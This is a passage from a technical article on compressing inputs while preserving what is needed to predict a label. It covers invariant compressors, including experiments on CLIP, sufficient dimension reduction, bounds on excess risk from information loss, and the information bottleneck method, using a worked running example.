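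The first test used points drawn from a banana-shaped distribution in the plane, with labels that depend only on a point's distance from the origin. A standard neural compressor divided the plane into small patches, while the invariant one divided it into rings. The area under the curve of bits against loss was 35.8 for the invariant compressor and 48.1 for the standard one, or about a quarter less. The paper describes the gain as "around 70%", which these areas do not support. When the labels depended only on a point's height, the invariant compressor divided the plane into horizontal stripes, and the rate fell from 4.86 to 2.93 bits at about the same loss.

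The second test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The researchers rotated the training and test images by up to 45 degrees either way, and also shifted, sheared and rescaled them, so the assumed invariance held by construction. With both compressors tuned to allow about 99% accuracy, the standard one used 130 bits per image and the invariant one used 48.

The number of bits per image depends heavily on the choice of augmentations. In single runs, mild augmentations gave 185 bits and stronger ones gave 79. Replacing each image with a random image of the same digit gave 5.7 bits, close to the minimum of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits for naming a digit, but this requires labels for the training images. Accuracy rose at each step, from 96.2% to 97.9% to 99.1%.

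The largest test used CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Roughly speaking, two images count as equivalent here if one caption would fit both. Dubois and colleagues froze CLIP, trained a small compressor on its output using a separate set of images, and tested the combination on eight datasets they had not used to train the compressor. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier on the compressed representations.

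| Dataset | JPEG, bits per image | Compressed CLIP, bits per image | Accuracy, compressed CLIP | Accuracy, uncompressed CLIP | Accuracy, network trained on raw images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,490,000 | 1,350 | 76.3% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| STL10 | 47,100 | 1,340 | 98.7% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| PCam (tissue slides) | 96,000 | 1,490 | 80.9% | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Cars | 192,000 | 1,470 | 79.6% | 80.8% | 49.1% |
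| CIFAR10 | 10,500 | 1,410 | 95.2% | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| Food | 154,000 | 1,270 | 88.3% | 88.5% | 81.8% |
| Pets | 181,000 | 1,210 | 89.5% | 89.7% | 90.4% |
| Caltech101 | 169,000 | 1,340 | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.5% |

The saving over JPEG ranges from 7-fold on CIFAR10 to 1,104-fold on ImageNet. Nearly all of that range comes from the size of the JPEG files, because the compressed representation takes about the same number of bits on every dataset. CLIP's input is a reduced 224-pixel version of each image, so part of the saving on large photographs comes from the lower resolution. A cleaner comparison is with CLIP's own output, which takes 15,200 bits. The compressor made it about 11 times smaller, and accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points except on the tissue slides, where it fell by 3.6.

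The discarded information cannot be recovered. Dubois and colleagues warn that a representation built around captions may make it impossible to outline objects in an image, and they suggest keeping one original copy and compressing only the duplicates.

### Later work on families of labels

*Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations* (2022) applies maximal invariants to networks that learn from unlabelled data, and weakens the assumption so that equivalent inputs need only share their most likely label. In the running example, a, b, c and d could then form one equivalence class. By the argument of the previous section, a maximal invariant under this weaker assumption is sufficient for the error rate, but not always for log loss.

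Furutanpey and Bunte (2026), in *On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding*, replace the family of all invariant labels with an explicit list. In one of their examples, the input contains a number S from 0 to 5, all equally likely, and a feature merges the values into {0,1}, {2,3} and {4,5}. The feature is sufficient for a noisy label that records whether S is at least 2. It fails if we add a label for whether S is at least 3, because it can't separate 2 from 3. Even without noise, the best guess of the new label from the feature would be wrong one time in six. If the added threshold is 4 instead, the feature is sufficient for both labels, although this pair requires more bits than the first pair (1.585 against 1.459). So the number of bits that a set of labels requires doesn't determine whether a given feature is sufficient for them.

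Furutanpey and Bunte also found that merging inputs in a way that preserves the lowest possible error rate can be a bad starting point for compressing further at a higher error rate. Suppose the best guess is always a fair bit Z, but the guess is wrong 5% of the time for half of the inputs and 45% of the time for the rest. Z alone achieves the lowest possible error rate, 25%. If we accept an error rate of 30% to save bits, an encoder given only Z needs 0.531 bits per input, while one that is also given which inputs are noisy needs 0.337, because it can concentrate its mistakes on inputs where the guess was nearly a coin toss anyway.

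### Linear reductions

When the input X is a list of measurements, people often assume that the label Y depends on only a few weighted sums of them. Sufficient dimension reduction looks for a matrix B, with fewer rows than X has entries, such that Y is independent of X given BX. This is also a symmetry assumption, in which two inputs are equivalent if they differ by a vector v with Bv = 0, and BX is the maximal invariant.

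Zhou and colleagues use a model in which the label is f(BX) plus noise that is independent of X. BX is then sufficient whatever the function f is, so one can compress the input to BX without knowing f. This still requires knowing or estimating B.

The classic way to estimate B is sliced inverse regression, which Li introduced in 1991. It rescales the inputs to have mean zero, unit variance and no correlations, sorts the examples into slices by label value, and averages the inputs within each slice. The directions in which these averages vary most give the rows of B, after undoing the rescaling. The method needs no model of p(y|x), but Huang and colleagues note that this family of methods assumes that the expected input given BX is a linear function of BX and that the covariance of the input given BX is constant. Normally distributed inputs meet both conditions.

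The method can still miss a direction. If Y is the square of a normally distributed measurement with mean zero, plus noise, positive and negative values cancel and the measurement averages about zero in every slice. Later methods drop the conditions on the inputs, for instance by measuring dependence with mutual information. But a linear map may be unsuitable, since no single weighted sum of a point's two coordinates determines its distance from the origin. A rotation-invariant label therefore generally needs a nonlinear reduction.

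When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, an exact test can determine whether a linear representation LX is sufficient for predicting Y. Let R = Σ_yx Σ_x⁻¹, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of X, assumed invertible, and Σ_yx is the covariance between Y and X. The rows of R are the coefficients of the best linear prediction of Y from X. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, prove that LX is sufficient if and only if R = ΩL for some matrix Ω, that is, if and only if the row space of L contains the row space of R.

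The reason is that, given X = x, the label is normal with mean Rx (if both variables have mean zero) and a covariance that doesn't depend on x. The label distribution therefore varies only through Rx, and LX is sufficient exactly when it determines Rx. Tavakoli and Bose also give the information deficit when the condition fails:

ε = ½ Σ [log(1 − ρᵢ(L)²) − log(1 − ρᵢ²)],

where the ρᵢ are the canonical correlations between X and Y, and the ρᵢ(L) are those between LX and Y. When Y is a single number there is only one canonical correlation, the ordinary correlation between Y and its best linear prediction.

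As an example, suppose that one microphone records speech plus hum, a second records only the hum, and the label is the speech plus some independent noise, with all three sources having variance 1. The second microphone is uncorrelated with the label, so it is tempting to drop it. But the best prediction is the first recording minus the second, so R = (1, −1). The single difference is sufficient, and the first recording alone is not. The squared correlation falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the deficit is ½ log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.29 bits out of 0.5. What decides whether a measurement can go is its regression coefficient, not its correlation with the label. (The Gaussian solution of the information bottleneck, which a later section covers, rescales a fixed set of such directions according to the compression price.)

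### When the assumed symmetry is false

Everything above depends on equivalent inputs having the same label distribution. Suppose a digit classifier treats all rotations of an image as equivalent. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so the two digits fall into the same equivalence class. If all ten digits are equally common and every rotated 6 matches some 9, a rule that sees only the maximal invariant has to guess between 6 and 9 on a fifth of the images. Its error rate is at least 10%, and the information deficit is 0.2 bits. Later training cannot fix this, because the representation no longer distinguishes the two digits.

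Dubois and colleagues rotated their digits by at most 45 degrees, which keeps 6s and 9s distinct only because MNIST digits start out nearly upright. If one image is equivalent to a second, and the second to a third, then the first is equivalent to the third. So if the originals included digits at every tilt, a chain of small rotations would make a 6 equivalent to a 9.

One way to look for a false symmetry is to train a predictor on the original inputs and compare its predictions for unseen inputs that the symmetry treats as equivalent. If the symmetry holds and the predictor is good, the predicted probabilities should agree within each equivalence class. They would differ sharply between a 6 and the same image turned upside down. The test works only if the predictor was not trained on augmented copies with unchanged labels, because that training forces its predictions to agree. Disagreement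 doesn't prove the symmetry false, because a predictor can also fail on tilted digits when its training data had too few of them. Collecting new labels for the augmented images from people who have not seen the originals would settle the question.

When labels are noisy, comparing single labels is misleading. In the running example, the labels of c and d differ 49.5% of the time, even though merging c and d loses nothing needed to predict the label. One has to compare label frequencies instead, and detecting small differences takes a lot of data. For probabilities of 0.55 and 0.50, it takes about 800 labels for each input before the difference equals two standard errors.

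Dubois and colleagues tested their CLIP compressor by counting images that had the same code but different labels, and concluded that prediction from the codes could be lossless on these datasets. This is weak evidence because two images almost never share a code of more than 1,000 bits, so nearly any representation of that size would pass the test, including an encrypted copy of the image. In a separate experiment on STL10, their variational invariant compressor passed the same kind of test while classification accuracy fell by 16 percentage points.

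## Measuring what an inexact merging costs

Most useful mergings are slightly inexact. A symmetry may hold only roughly, or someone short of storage may knowingly merge inputs whose label distributions differ. The excess risk measures how much this worsens prediction, and it depends on the loss function.

Two earlier mergings of the running example serve as test cases. The high merging puts a and b, which have probability 0.95 of Y=1, in one cell with c and d, which have probability 0.55, so the merged cell has P(Y=1|t) = 0.75. The low merging instead puts c and d in one cell with e and f, which have probability 0.10, so that cell has P(Y=1|t) = 0.325. Each merging leaves the remaining pair in its own cell.

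Since p(y|t) is the average of p(y|x) over the inputs in a cell, the best prediction from T alone is the one that would be best for a single input with label distribution p(y|t).

### Log loss: the information deficit

Under log loss, forecasting q for an input x costs D(p(·|x) ‖ q) more than the best forecast. Averaged over a cell, this extra cost splits in two:

Σ p(x|t) D(p(·|x) ‖ q) = Σ p(x|t) D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|t)) + D(p(·|t) ‖ q).

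Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q is the cell's own label distribution. What remains is the cost of the merging:

excess log loss = Σ p(x) D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|t(x))).

As Nikolaou notes, the lowest log loss of a rule that predicts Y from T is H(Y|T). The lowest for a rule that predicts Y from X is H(Y|X), so using T instead of X raises the lowest log loss by H(Y|T) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), which is the information deficit ε.

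In the high merging, a forecast of 0.75 loses 0.208 bits when the true probability is 0.95 and 0.135 bits when it is 0.55. The average loss is 0.172 bits, and the cell holds two thirds of the probability, so ε = 0.114 bits. In the low merging, the losses are 0.154 bits for c and d and 0.203 bits for e and f, so ε = 0.119 bits. A deficit of 0.114 bits means that the forecast probability of the label that occurs is, on geometric average, about 8% lower than with the full input.

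*Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) shows that the deficit also limits the excess risk for a related logarithmic loss. For example, an investor who wants the highest long-run growth rate and sees T instead of X loses at most a factor of 2^ε in wealth per period. For the high merging, that is about 8%.

### Squared loss: the variance within cells

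Under squared loss, predicting q for an input x costs (q − E[Y|x])² more than the best prediction. The best single prediction for a cell is E[Y|t], the average of the conditional means in it, so

excess squared loss = Σ p(x) (E[Y|x] − E[Y|t(x)])².

Györfi and colleagues describe the increase in squared loss as the variance of the conditional mean within the cells. In the high merging, the conditional mean of every input in the merged cell is 0.20 away from the cell's mean, so the increase is ⅔ × 0.20² = 0.027. In the low merging, the distance is 0.225 and the increase is 0.034. These are increases of 21% and 26% over 0.128, the lowest squared loss with the full input.

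For both mergings, a slight increase in log loss comes with a slight increase in squared loss, but the two losses need not rise together. If the insurer's two kinds of customer from the earlier example are equally common, merging them does not increase squared loss, but the deficit is a full bit.

### The error rate: who gets outvoted

Under zero-one loss, the best guess for a cell is its likeliest label ŷ. The cost is

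excess error = Σ p(x) [max_y p(y|x) − p(ŷ|x)].

An input adds to this sum only if its likeliest label differs from ŷ, and then it adds the gap between the two labels' probabilities. In the high merging, label 1 is the best guess for all four inputs in the merged cell, so the error rate stays at 20%. In the low merging, the best guess for the cell is 0, although 1 is likelier for c and d. Guessing 0 for those two inputs is wrong 10 percentage points more often than guessing 1. They make up a third of the inputs, so the error rate rises by 3.3 points, to 23.3%.

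This formula needs p(y|x) for every input. A bound that needs only ε follows in four steps.

1. Within a cell, write y*(x) for the likeliest label of input x. The average of p(ŷ|x) over the cell is p(ŷ|t), and p(ŷ|t) is at least p(y*(x)|t), since ŷ is the cell's likeliest label. The excess error is therefore at most the average of p(y*(x)|x) − p(y*(x)|t).

2. The total variation distance between two distributions, TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Each term in step 1 is such a difference. The excess error is therefore at most the average of TV(p(·|x), p(·|t)).

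3. Pinsker's inequality turns this distance into a divergence: TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2), with D in nats.

4. The average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. Averaging over all inputs gives

excess error ≤ √(ε/2), with ε in nats.

Pinsker's inequality has a short proof. With two labels, let p and q be the probabilities of label 1. The derivative of D(p‖q) − 2(p − q)² with respect to q is (q − p)(1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) is never more than ¼, the second factor is never negative, so the expression falls until q = p, where it reaches its minimum of zero, and rises afterwards. The case of more labels reduces to two by grouping the labels to which P gives the higher probability and grouping the rest, because this leaves the total variation distance unchanged and cannot increase the divergence.

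Tavakoli and Bose use the same combination of Pinsker's inequality and averaging. They also derive from it a limit on how much a deficit can worsen the whole trade-off between size and prediction, the subject of the next section.

For squared loss, Pinsker's inequality also improves on the square root by giving a bound proportional to ε. If labels lie between 0 and 1, two conditional means differ by at most the total variation distance, so the squared difference is at most D/2. The excess squared loss is then at most ε/2, with ε in nats. This bound is 0.040 for the high merging, where the actual excess is 0.027, and 0.041 for the low merging, where the actual excess is 0.034.

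### The two mergings compared

| Cost | High merging, {a,b,c,d} | Low merging, {c,d,e,f} |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss (information deficit ε) | 0.114 bits | 0.119 bits |
| Squared loss | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| Error rate | 0 points | 3.3 points |
| Average total variation distance | 13.3 points | 15.0 points |
| Bound on the error rate, √(ε/2) | 19.9 points | 20.3 points |

The two mergings have deficits within 5% of each other, but the high merging leaves accuracy at 80% while the low merging reduces it to 76.7%. The bound on the loss of accuracy is about 20 points for both. That is six times the actual loss from the low merging, and it is uninformative for the high merging, which loses no accuracy.

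Part of the reason is that the bound has to cover many loss functions at once. Györfi and colleagues prove that if penalties lie between 0 and M, the excess risk is at most M√(ε/2). The argument resembles the garbling in Blackwell's theorem. Someone who sees only t draws a fake input x′ from p(x|t) and makes the prediction that would be best for x′. Given t, x′ has the same distribution as the real input x but is independent of the label y. The total variation distance between the pairs (x, y) and (x′, y) is the average distance in the table, so the expected penalty rises by at most M times that distance.

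In the low merging, the fake-input rule guesses 1 in half of cases within the merged cell and is wrong half the time there. This raises the overall error rate by exactly 15 percentage points, which equals the average total variation distance. Always guessing 0 is much better than using the fake-input rule.

The high merging increases the expected loss under the earlier loss function that counts false positives double. So any bound on the increase in expected loss that holds for every loss function with penalties up to 2 must be greater than zero for this merging.

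Györfi and colleagues remark that their general bound is not tight, but some mergings come very close to it under the error rate. Suppose the input has two equally likely values, with P(Y=1|x) = 0.55 for one and 0.45 for the other, and T merges them. The error rate rises from 45% to 50%, a rise of 5 percentage points. The deficit is 0.0072 bits, or 0.0050 nats, which gives a bound of 5.004 points. This deficit is about 16 times smaller than that of the low merging, but accuracy falls 1.5 times as much. Closer pairs of probabilities come even closer to the bound, so for small deficits no formula that uses only ε can do better in general.

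Ranking representations by their deficit can therefore place a less accurate one above a more accurate one. When T merges inputs that have the same most likely label but differ in how certain it is, the deficit is large but accuracy doesn't fall. The deficit is small when T merges inputs with different most likely labels, each only slightly favored, yet this lowers accuracy by as much as a deficit of that size allows.

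### Counting only the information that the best guess needs

Silva, Tobar and colleagues (2024), in *Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations*, study this mismatch directly. Their information loss is the deficit I(X;Y|T), and their operation loss is the excess error. They add a third quantity. Let Ũ be the best guess of the label from the full input. The weak information loss is

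I(Ũ;Y|T),

the information about the label that the best guess has and T lacks. It is never larger than the deficit, because Ũ is computed from X.

In the high merging, Ũ is 1 for every input in the merged cell, so it adds no information once the cell is known. The weak information loss is therefore zero, although the deficit is 0.114 bits. In the low merging, Ũ separates c and d from e and f, the only distinction within the cell that matters for predicting the label, so the weak information loss equals the full deficit of 0.119 bits. The two mergings thus have nearly equal deficits but very different weak information losses.

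Silva and colleagues prove that if the weak information loss is zero, the excess error is zero too. They also prove that for any sequence of representations, including ones with continuous values, if the weak information loss tends to zero, so does the excess error.

The square-root bound is a quick way to see why. Ũ and T together achieve the lowest possible error rate, so we can treat the pair as the input. The deficit of T relative to the pair is I(Ũ;Y|T), measured in nats, so its excess error is at most √(I(Ũ;Y|T)/2). For the high merging, this bound is correctly zero.

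Silva and colleagues get tighter bounds by working cell by cell and using a result of Ho and Verdú on the least information that can produce a given improvement in the error rate. Suppose the label has two values, and h(r) is the entropy of an event with probability r. If the best guess from T is wrong with probability m in some cell, and Ũ reduces this to r, then Ũ must provide at least h(m) − h(r) bits about the label within that cell.

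In the merged cell of the low merging, m is 32.5% and Ũ has 0.179 bits of information about the label. Since h(0.325) is 0.910, h(r) must be at least 0.731, so r is at least 20.5%. The merging therefore raises the error rate by at most 12 points in that cell and 8 points overall. The true overall increase is 3.3 points, and the square-root bound is 20.3. The new bound is tighter than the square-root bound because it uses m, which is usually easy to estimate since a merged cell contains many examples.

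### When the weaker condition is also necessary

Silva and colleagues prove that if only one rule achieves the lowest error rate, the weak condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so the excess error tends to zero exactly when the weak information loss does. The case of zero excess error shows why. The best rule based on T then has the same error rate as the best rule based on X, so the two rules must agree on almost every input. This makes Ũ a function of T, so it cannot add any information to T.

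The argument can fail when two labels are equally likely. Silva and colleagues break ties by taking the lowest-numbered label, so in the earlier variant, where the probability for c and d is 0.50, Ũ is 0 for c and d. The high merging still keeps the error rate as low as possible, but Ũ now separates c and d from a and b, and the weak information loss is 0.137 bits.

Silva and colleagues also give an example in which the gap between the two conditions never closes. The label has two equally likely values, and the input is a number drawn from a normal distribution with mean K for one label and −K for the other. The best guess depends only on the sign of the number. T records whether the number lies below −1/(2i), between −1/(2i) and 1/(2i), or above 1/(2i). As i grows, the middle interval shrinks, T gets closer to recording only the sign, and the weak information loss tends to zero.

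With K and the standard deviation both equal to 1, the lowest error rate is 15.9%. T adds 2.9 percentage points to that rate when i is 1, and 0.03 points when i is 10. But however large i becomes, T still loses about 0.12 bits of information about the label, because the number has about 0.49 bits and its sign has 0.37. A number far from zero is much stronger evidence than one close to zero, and T discards that difference.

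The weak information loss is of little use as a training target because computing it requires the best guess, which the learner is trying to find. Silva and colleagues replace Ũ with any function known to determine the best guess for a whole family of problems. If a symmetry leaves the best guess unchanged in every problem of the family, a maximal invariant of that symmetry is such a function. T then must keep all the information that the maximal invariant has about the label, and it may lose the rest.

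### Experiments with partitions of the plane

Silva and colleagues compared these measures numerically. Their inputs were points in the plane from four equally likely classes, each a round normal cloud centred in a different quadrant, so the best guess is the quadrant. They merged points into cells in four ways:

- a uniform square grid;
- a partition with nearly equal numbers of points in every cell;
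- a tree that repeatedly splits cells at the median of one coordinate;
- an asymmetric partition, designed with knowledge of the problem, whose lines close in on the boundaries between the quadrants.

They built the data-driven partitions from 10,000 points and estimated both losses from a million more, with up to 1,000 cells.

The deficits of the grid, the equal-count partition and the tree shrank towards zero as the number of cells grew, but the asymmetric partition's deficit did not. The asymmetric partition's excess error was still almost zero with 20 or more cells, and clearly lower than that of the grid or the equal-count partition.

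The deficit was also a poor guide to the error rates of the other three partitions. Between 50 and 400 cells, the equal-count partition lost less information than the grid but had a marginally higher error rate. The tree was clearly more accurate than both, which its deficit did not predict. Its median splits happened to fall close to the quadrant boundaries, so it found the best rule with fewer than 10 cells. The weak information loss predicted the order of the error rates better, especially below about 100 cells.

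When Silva and colleagues rotated the clouds, the partitions with lines parallel to the axes needed over 800 cells to approach zero excess error. The asymmetric partition, rotated to match, again had the lowest error at every size, and its deficit again did not vanish.

Silva and colleagues ran two further tests to measure the gain from knowing a symmetry. In one, five classes lay along a line, so only the position along the line mattered. In the other, three classes shared a centre and differed in spread, so only the distance from the centre mattered. In both, they measured the information about the label that the relevant coordinate contained and T lacked. With the classes on a line, dividing the coordinate into 10 intervals did as well as the equal-count partition or the tree with more than 500 cells. With the classes around one centre, 10 intervals did better than any of the general-purpose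 partitions with 1,000 cells. The error rates showed the same advantage.

Silva and colleagues chose these small problems with known distributions so that they could calculate the best rule exactly. These examples show that the deficit can rank representations wrongly, but not how often it does so for images or text.

The paper also covers the case where nothing is known about the problem. It divides the region from −m to m in each coordinate into a grid of cells of width 2^−m and puts everything outside that region into one more cell. As m grows, the deficit tends to zero for every joint distribution of a numerical input and a label with finitely many values, so the excess error does too. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. For an input with d coordinates there are (m·2^(m+1))^d + 1 cells in total, which for m = 3 is 2,305 in the plane and about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ in ten dimensions.

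### Newer bounds on the excess risk

Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, look for a better quantity than ε to put under the square root. Let P be the true joint distribution of input and label within a cell, and Q the distribution that would hold if they were independent there. The deficit is the average of D(P‖Q) over the cells. Omanwar and colleagues replace D(P‖Q) with

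[α D(P‖M) + (1 − α) D(Q‖M)] / (α(1 − α)), where M = αP + (1 − α)Q.

The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence with weight α, a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. As α tends to 0, the expression tends to D(P‖Q), which gives the older bound. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so one can calculate several and keep the smallest.

Omanwar and colleagues' main test uses a label with k possible values. X equals the label 85% of the time and is a random wrong value otherwise. T equals X 95% of the time and is a random different value otherwise. They found that the Jensen–Shannon version was tighter than the older bound over a range of α, and that both the range and the improvement grew with k. If all labels are equally likely, the numbers for α = ½ are easy to compute.

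| Number of labels | Deficit | True excess error | Bound from ε | Jensen–Shannon bound, α = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.081 bits | 3.5 points | 16.8 points | 16.2 points |
| 200 | 0.421 bits | 4.2 points | 38.2 points | 24.5 points |

The actual loss in accuracy hardly changes with the number of labels, but the deficit grows fivefold. When T gives the wrong label and X gives the right one, the true label has a probability near zero given T alone. With 200 labels, it is nearly 900 times more likely given X. The logarithm of that ratio dominates the deficit, although a wrong guess counts as one error however improbable the label was. Setting α = ½ limits this effect because neither P nor Q can then be more than twice M.

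The improved bound is still almost six times the true loss from merging. In the running example, it is no improvement for the low merging, where α = ½ gives 20.9 points, compared with 20.3 from ε.

Omanwar and colleagues also tried two other divergences. The version based on the Rényi divergence beat the older bound for some settings, but the Jensen–Shannon version was consistently better. The version based on Sibson's mutual information gave no gain in the test with k labels. The older bound already covers losses with no fixed maximum if they have light tails, and the new bounds do too, even when the typical size of the loss varies with the label. In two examples with normally distributed noise, the Jensen–Shannon version was tighter for α up to about 0.3 in one and about 0.7 in the other.

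### How an average hides harm to rare inputs

Every measure so far is an average over inputs, so a small value can hide serious errors on a few of them. Suppose a cell contains 100 equally likely inputs. The probability of label 1 is 0.95 for 99 of them and 0.05 for the last, which might be a rare kind of patient in whom a common symptom points to the opposite diagnosis.

The merged cell has P(Y=1|t) = 0.941, so the best guess is 1 for everyone. Here is what the merging does within the cell.

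| | The 99 common inputs | The rare input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate with the full input | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate after merging | 5% | 95% | 5.9% |
| Extra log loss | 0.001 bits | 3.60 bits | 0.037 bits |

The average error rate rises by 0.9 points and the deficit is 0.037 bits, a third of the deficit in the high merging. The best rule is now almost always wrong on the rare input, which accounts for 97% of the deficit.

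No input can contribute more than the whole average extra loss, so the extra loss at an input x is at most that average divided by p(x). In this cell, the limit for the rare input is 0.037/0.01 = 3.7 bits, close to the actual 3.60. This limit is weaker for rarer inputs. With a million equally likely inputs, a rise of 0.01 percentage points in the average error rate could mean that predictions for 100 inputs went from always right to always wrong.

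*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) makes the same point about agents that act over time and merge the situations they face. The average distortion limits the worst-case distortion only if every situation that could be heavily distorted is probable enough, and even then the limit may be loose.

If the rare input became as common as the other 99 combined, the same rule would be wrong half the time. A later section covers such changes in how often inputs occur.

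Splitting the cell protects the rare input much more efficiently than changing the forecast for the whole cell. The single forecast that minimises the largest extra log loss is 0.5, which gives every input 0.714 bits of extra loss, about 19 times the original average. Giving the rare input its own cell adds only 0.081 bits to the entropy of T within the old cell and reduces the excess risk there to zero under every loss function. However, the rare input is hard to find because a dataset may contain only a handful of examples of it.

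## Trading size against prediction with the information bottleneck

Giving the rare input its own cell improved the predictions and made T slightly larger. Every split involves this trade-off, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) turned into an optimisation problem in *The information bottleneck method*. In the standard theory of lossy compression, the user must specify in advance how bad each distortion of the input is. Nobody has the right formula for speech, but a transcript shows which parts of the sound matter for recognising the words. In the same way, the information bottleneck uses the label to determine what is relevant in the input.

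The information bottleneck problem is to find a representation T with the largest I(T;Y) among those with I(X;T) of at most R bits. T may be random, with input x going to cell t with probability p(t|x). I(X;T) is the average number of bits per input needed to transmit T when many inputs are encoded together, and it equals the entropy of T when T is a function of X. The largest I(T;Y), plotted against R, is a concave curve that rises from zero and levels off at I(X;Y).

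To find points on the curve, one maximises

I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T),

where λ is the compression price. At the resulting point the slope of the curve is λ, so one more bit about the input would buy about λ more bits about the label. (The 1999 paper minimises I(X;T) − β I(T;Y), which is the same problem with β = 1/λ.) Prices of 1 or more are pointless. By the data-processing inequality I(T;Y) is never more than I(X;T), so the best T is then a constant.

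In the running example, the high merging {a,b,c,d}, {e,f} keeps 0.918 bits about the input and 0.300 about the label. Keeping all three pairs apart adds 0.667 bits about the input and 0.114 about the label, which is worthwhile if λ is below 0.172. Merging everything is better than the high merging if λ is above 0.326. The low merging {a,b}, {c,d,e,f} has the same size as the high merging but keeps only 0.295 bits about the label, so it is never the best choice. These comparisons cover only deterministic mergings, and random assignment can do better.

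### Deriving the solution

Since I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) − ε, maximising the objective is the same as minimising ε + λ I(X;T). The deficit is the average divergence between an input's label distribution and its cell's, which also holds when T is random. So the quantity to minimise is

Σ p(x) Σ p(t|x) [ D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|t)) + λ log₂ (p(t|x)/p(t)) ].

Suppose for the moment that the cell probabilities p(t) and the forecasts p(y|t) are fixed. Each input then has its own separate problem, and the solution is

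p(t|x) = p(t) · 2^(−D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|t))/λ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, call the right-hand side r(t|x). The inner sum equals λ D(p(·|x) ‖ r(·|x)) − λ log₂ Z(x), with both distributions in this divergence being over cells, and it is smallest when the two are equal.

An input therefore tends to go to large cells whose label distribution is close to its own, and a smaller penalty on size makes it more selective. Tishby and colleagues stress that the Kullback–Leibler divergence follows from the objective as the measure of closeness, and that they did not choose it.

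The formula is not yet an answer, because p(t) and p(y|t) themselves depend on the assignments. One starts with a guess and alternates three updates:

1. Reassign the inputs with the formula above.
2. Recompute the cell probabilities, p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x).
3. Recompute the forecasts, p(y|t) = Σ p(x|t) p(y|x).

Each update minimises the same quantity with the other two parts held fixed. Updates 2 and 3 do so because the average divergence from a set of distributions to a single distribution is smallest when that distribution is their average. The quantity never increases and can't fall below zero, so it must converge.

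### One update on the running example

The updates start from the high merging with λ = 0.2. The first cell has probability 2/3 and a forecast of 0.75 for label 1, and the second has probability 1/3 and a forecast of 0.10. The first update gives the following.

| Inputs | Divergence from the first cell | Divergence from the second cell | Probability of going to the first cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.208 bits | 2.877 bits | 1.000 |
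| c, d | 0.135 bits | 0.903 bits | 0.966 |
| e, f | 1.373 bits | 0 bits | 0.017 |

For c and d, the first cell has weight ⅔ × 2^(−0.135/0.2) = 0.417 and the second has weight ⅓ × 2^(−0.903/0.2) = 0.0146, so the first cell's share is 0.966.

The second and third updates give the first cell a probability of 0.661 and a forecast of 0.748, and the second cell a forecast of 0.115. After further rounds, the assignments converge, with c and d going to the first cell 93.5% of the time. The representation then holds 0.778 bits about the input, down from 0.918, and 0.278 bits about the label, down from 0.300. At this tradeoff weight, the reduction in input information outweighs the loss of label information, so the objective rises from 0.116 to 0.122 bits.

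Randomness helps only because I(X;T) measures the size. If size meant the number of cells, some fixed assignment would always do at least as well, because any random assignment is a mixture of fixed ones, and at least one of them keeps as much label information as the mixture.

### Why the updates can stop in the wrong place

Tishby and colleagues point out that their convergence proof does not show that the solution is unique, because the quantity being minimised is convex in each of its three parts separately but not in all of them together. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026), which extends the method to other measures of information, proves a similar result for its own algorithm. The objective never gets worse from one round to the next, but the algorithm may not reach the global optimum.

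The running example has two such stopping points. With λ = 0.2 again, if the updates start from the low merging instead of the high one, they leave c and d mostly with e and f and settle at an objective of 0.117 bits. No small change to that representation improves the objective, but starting from the high merging leads to 0.122 bits. With a third cell, the objective reaches about 0.13 bits, so neither two-cell solution is the best available.

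If every cell starts with the same forecast, the updates change nothing, because all inputs have the same probability of going to any given cell. A cell whose probability reaches exactly zero can never regain inputs, because p(t) multiplies its weight.

The usual remedies are to start from many random assignments and keep the best result, or to change the weight on size gradually and start each run from the previous solution. Tishby and colleagues suggest the second, beginning with a high weight, at which one cell is enough, and letting cells separate as the weight falls. Neither method is guaranteed to find the best solution.

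### Low prices and the coarsest sufficient representation

When λ is small, the solution approaches the coarsest sufficient representation. In the running example this is {a,b}, {c,d}, {e,f}, with a deficit of zero and a size of 1.585 bits, so its value of ε + λ I(X;T) is 1.585λ. The best representation at the same λ has a value no larger than this. Since both terms are nonnegative, its deficit is at most 1.585λ bits and its size at most 1.585 bits. As λ falls to zero, the deficit vanishes, and the only sufficient representation with no more than 1.585 bits is the coarsest one. With three cells and λ = 0.05, each input goes to its pair's cell more than 99.9% of the time.

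The weight λ on size must be above zero, because at λ = 0 the full input is as good as the three-cell representation.

The representation also needs enough cells to be sufficient. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016), a review of methods for biophysics, notes that when λ tends to zero, each input goes with certainty to the cell with the closest label distribution. With only two cells, the high merging is a stopping point because c and d are closer to the forecast of 0.75 than to 0.10. The low merging is also a stopping point because c and d are closer to 0.325 than to 0.95, but neither merging is sufficient.

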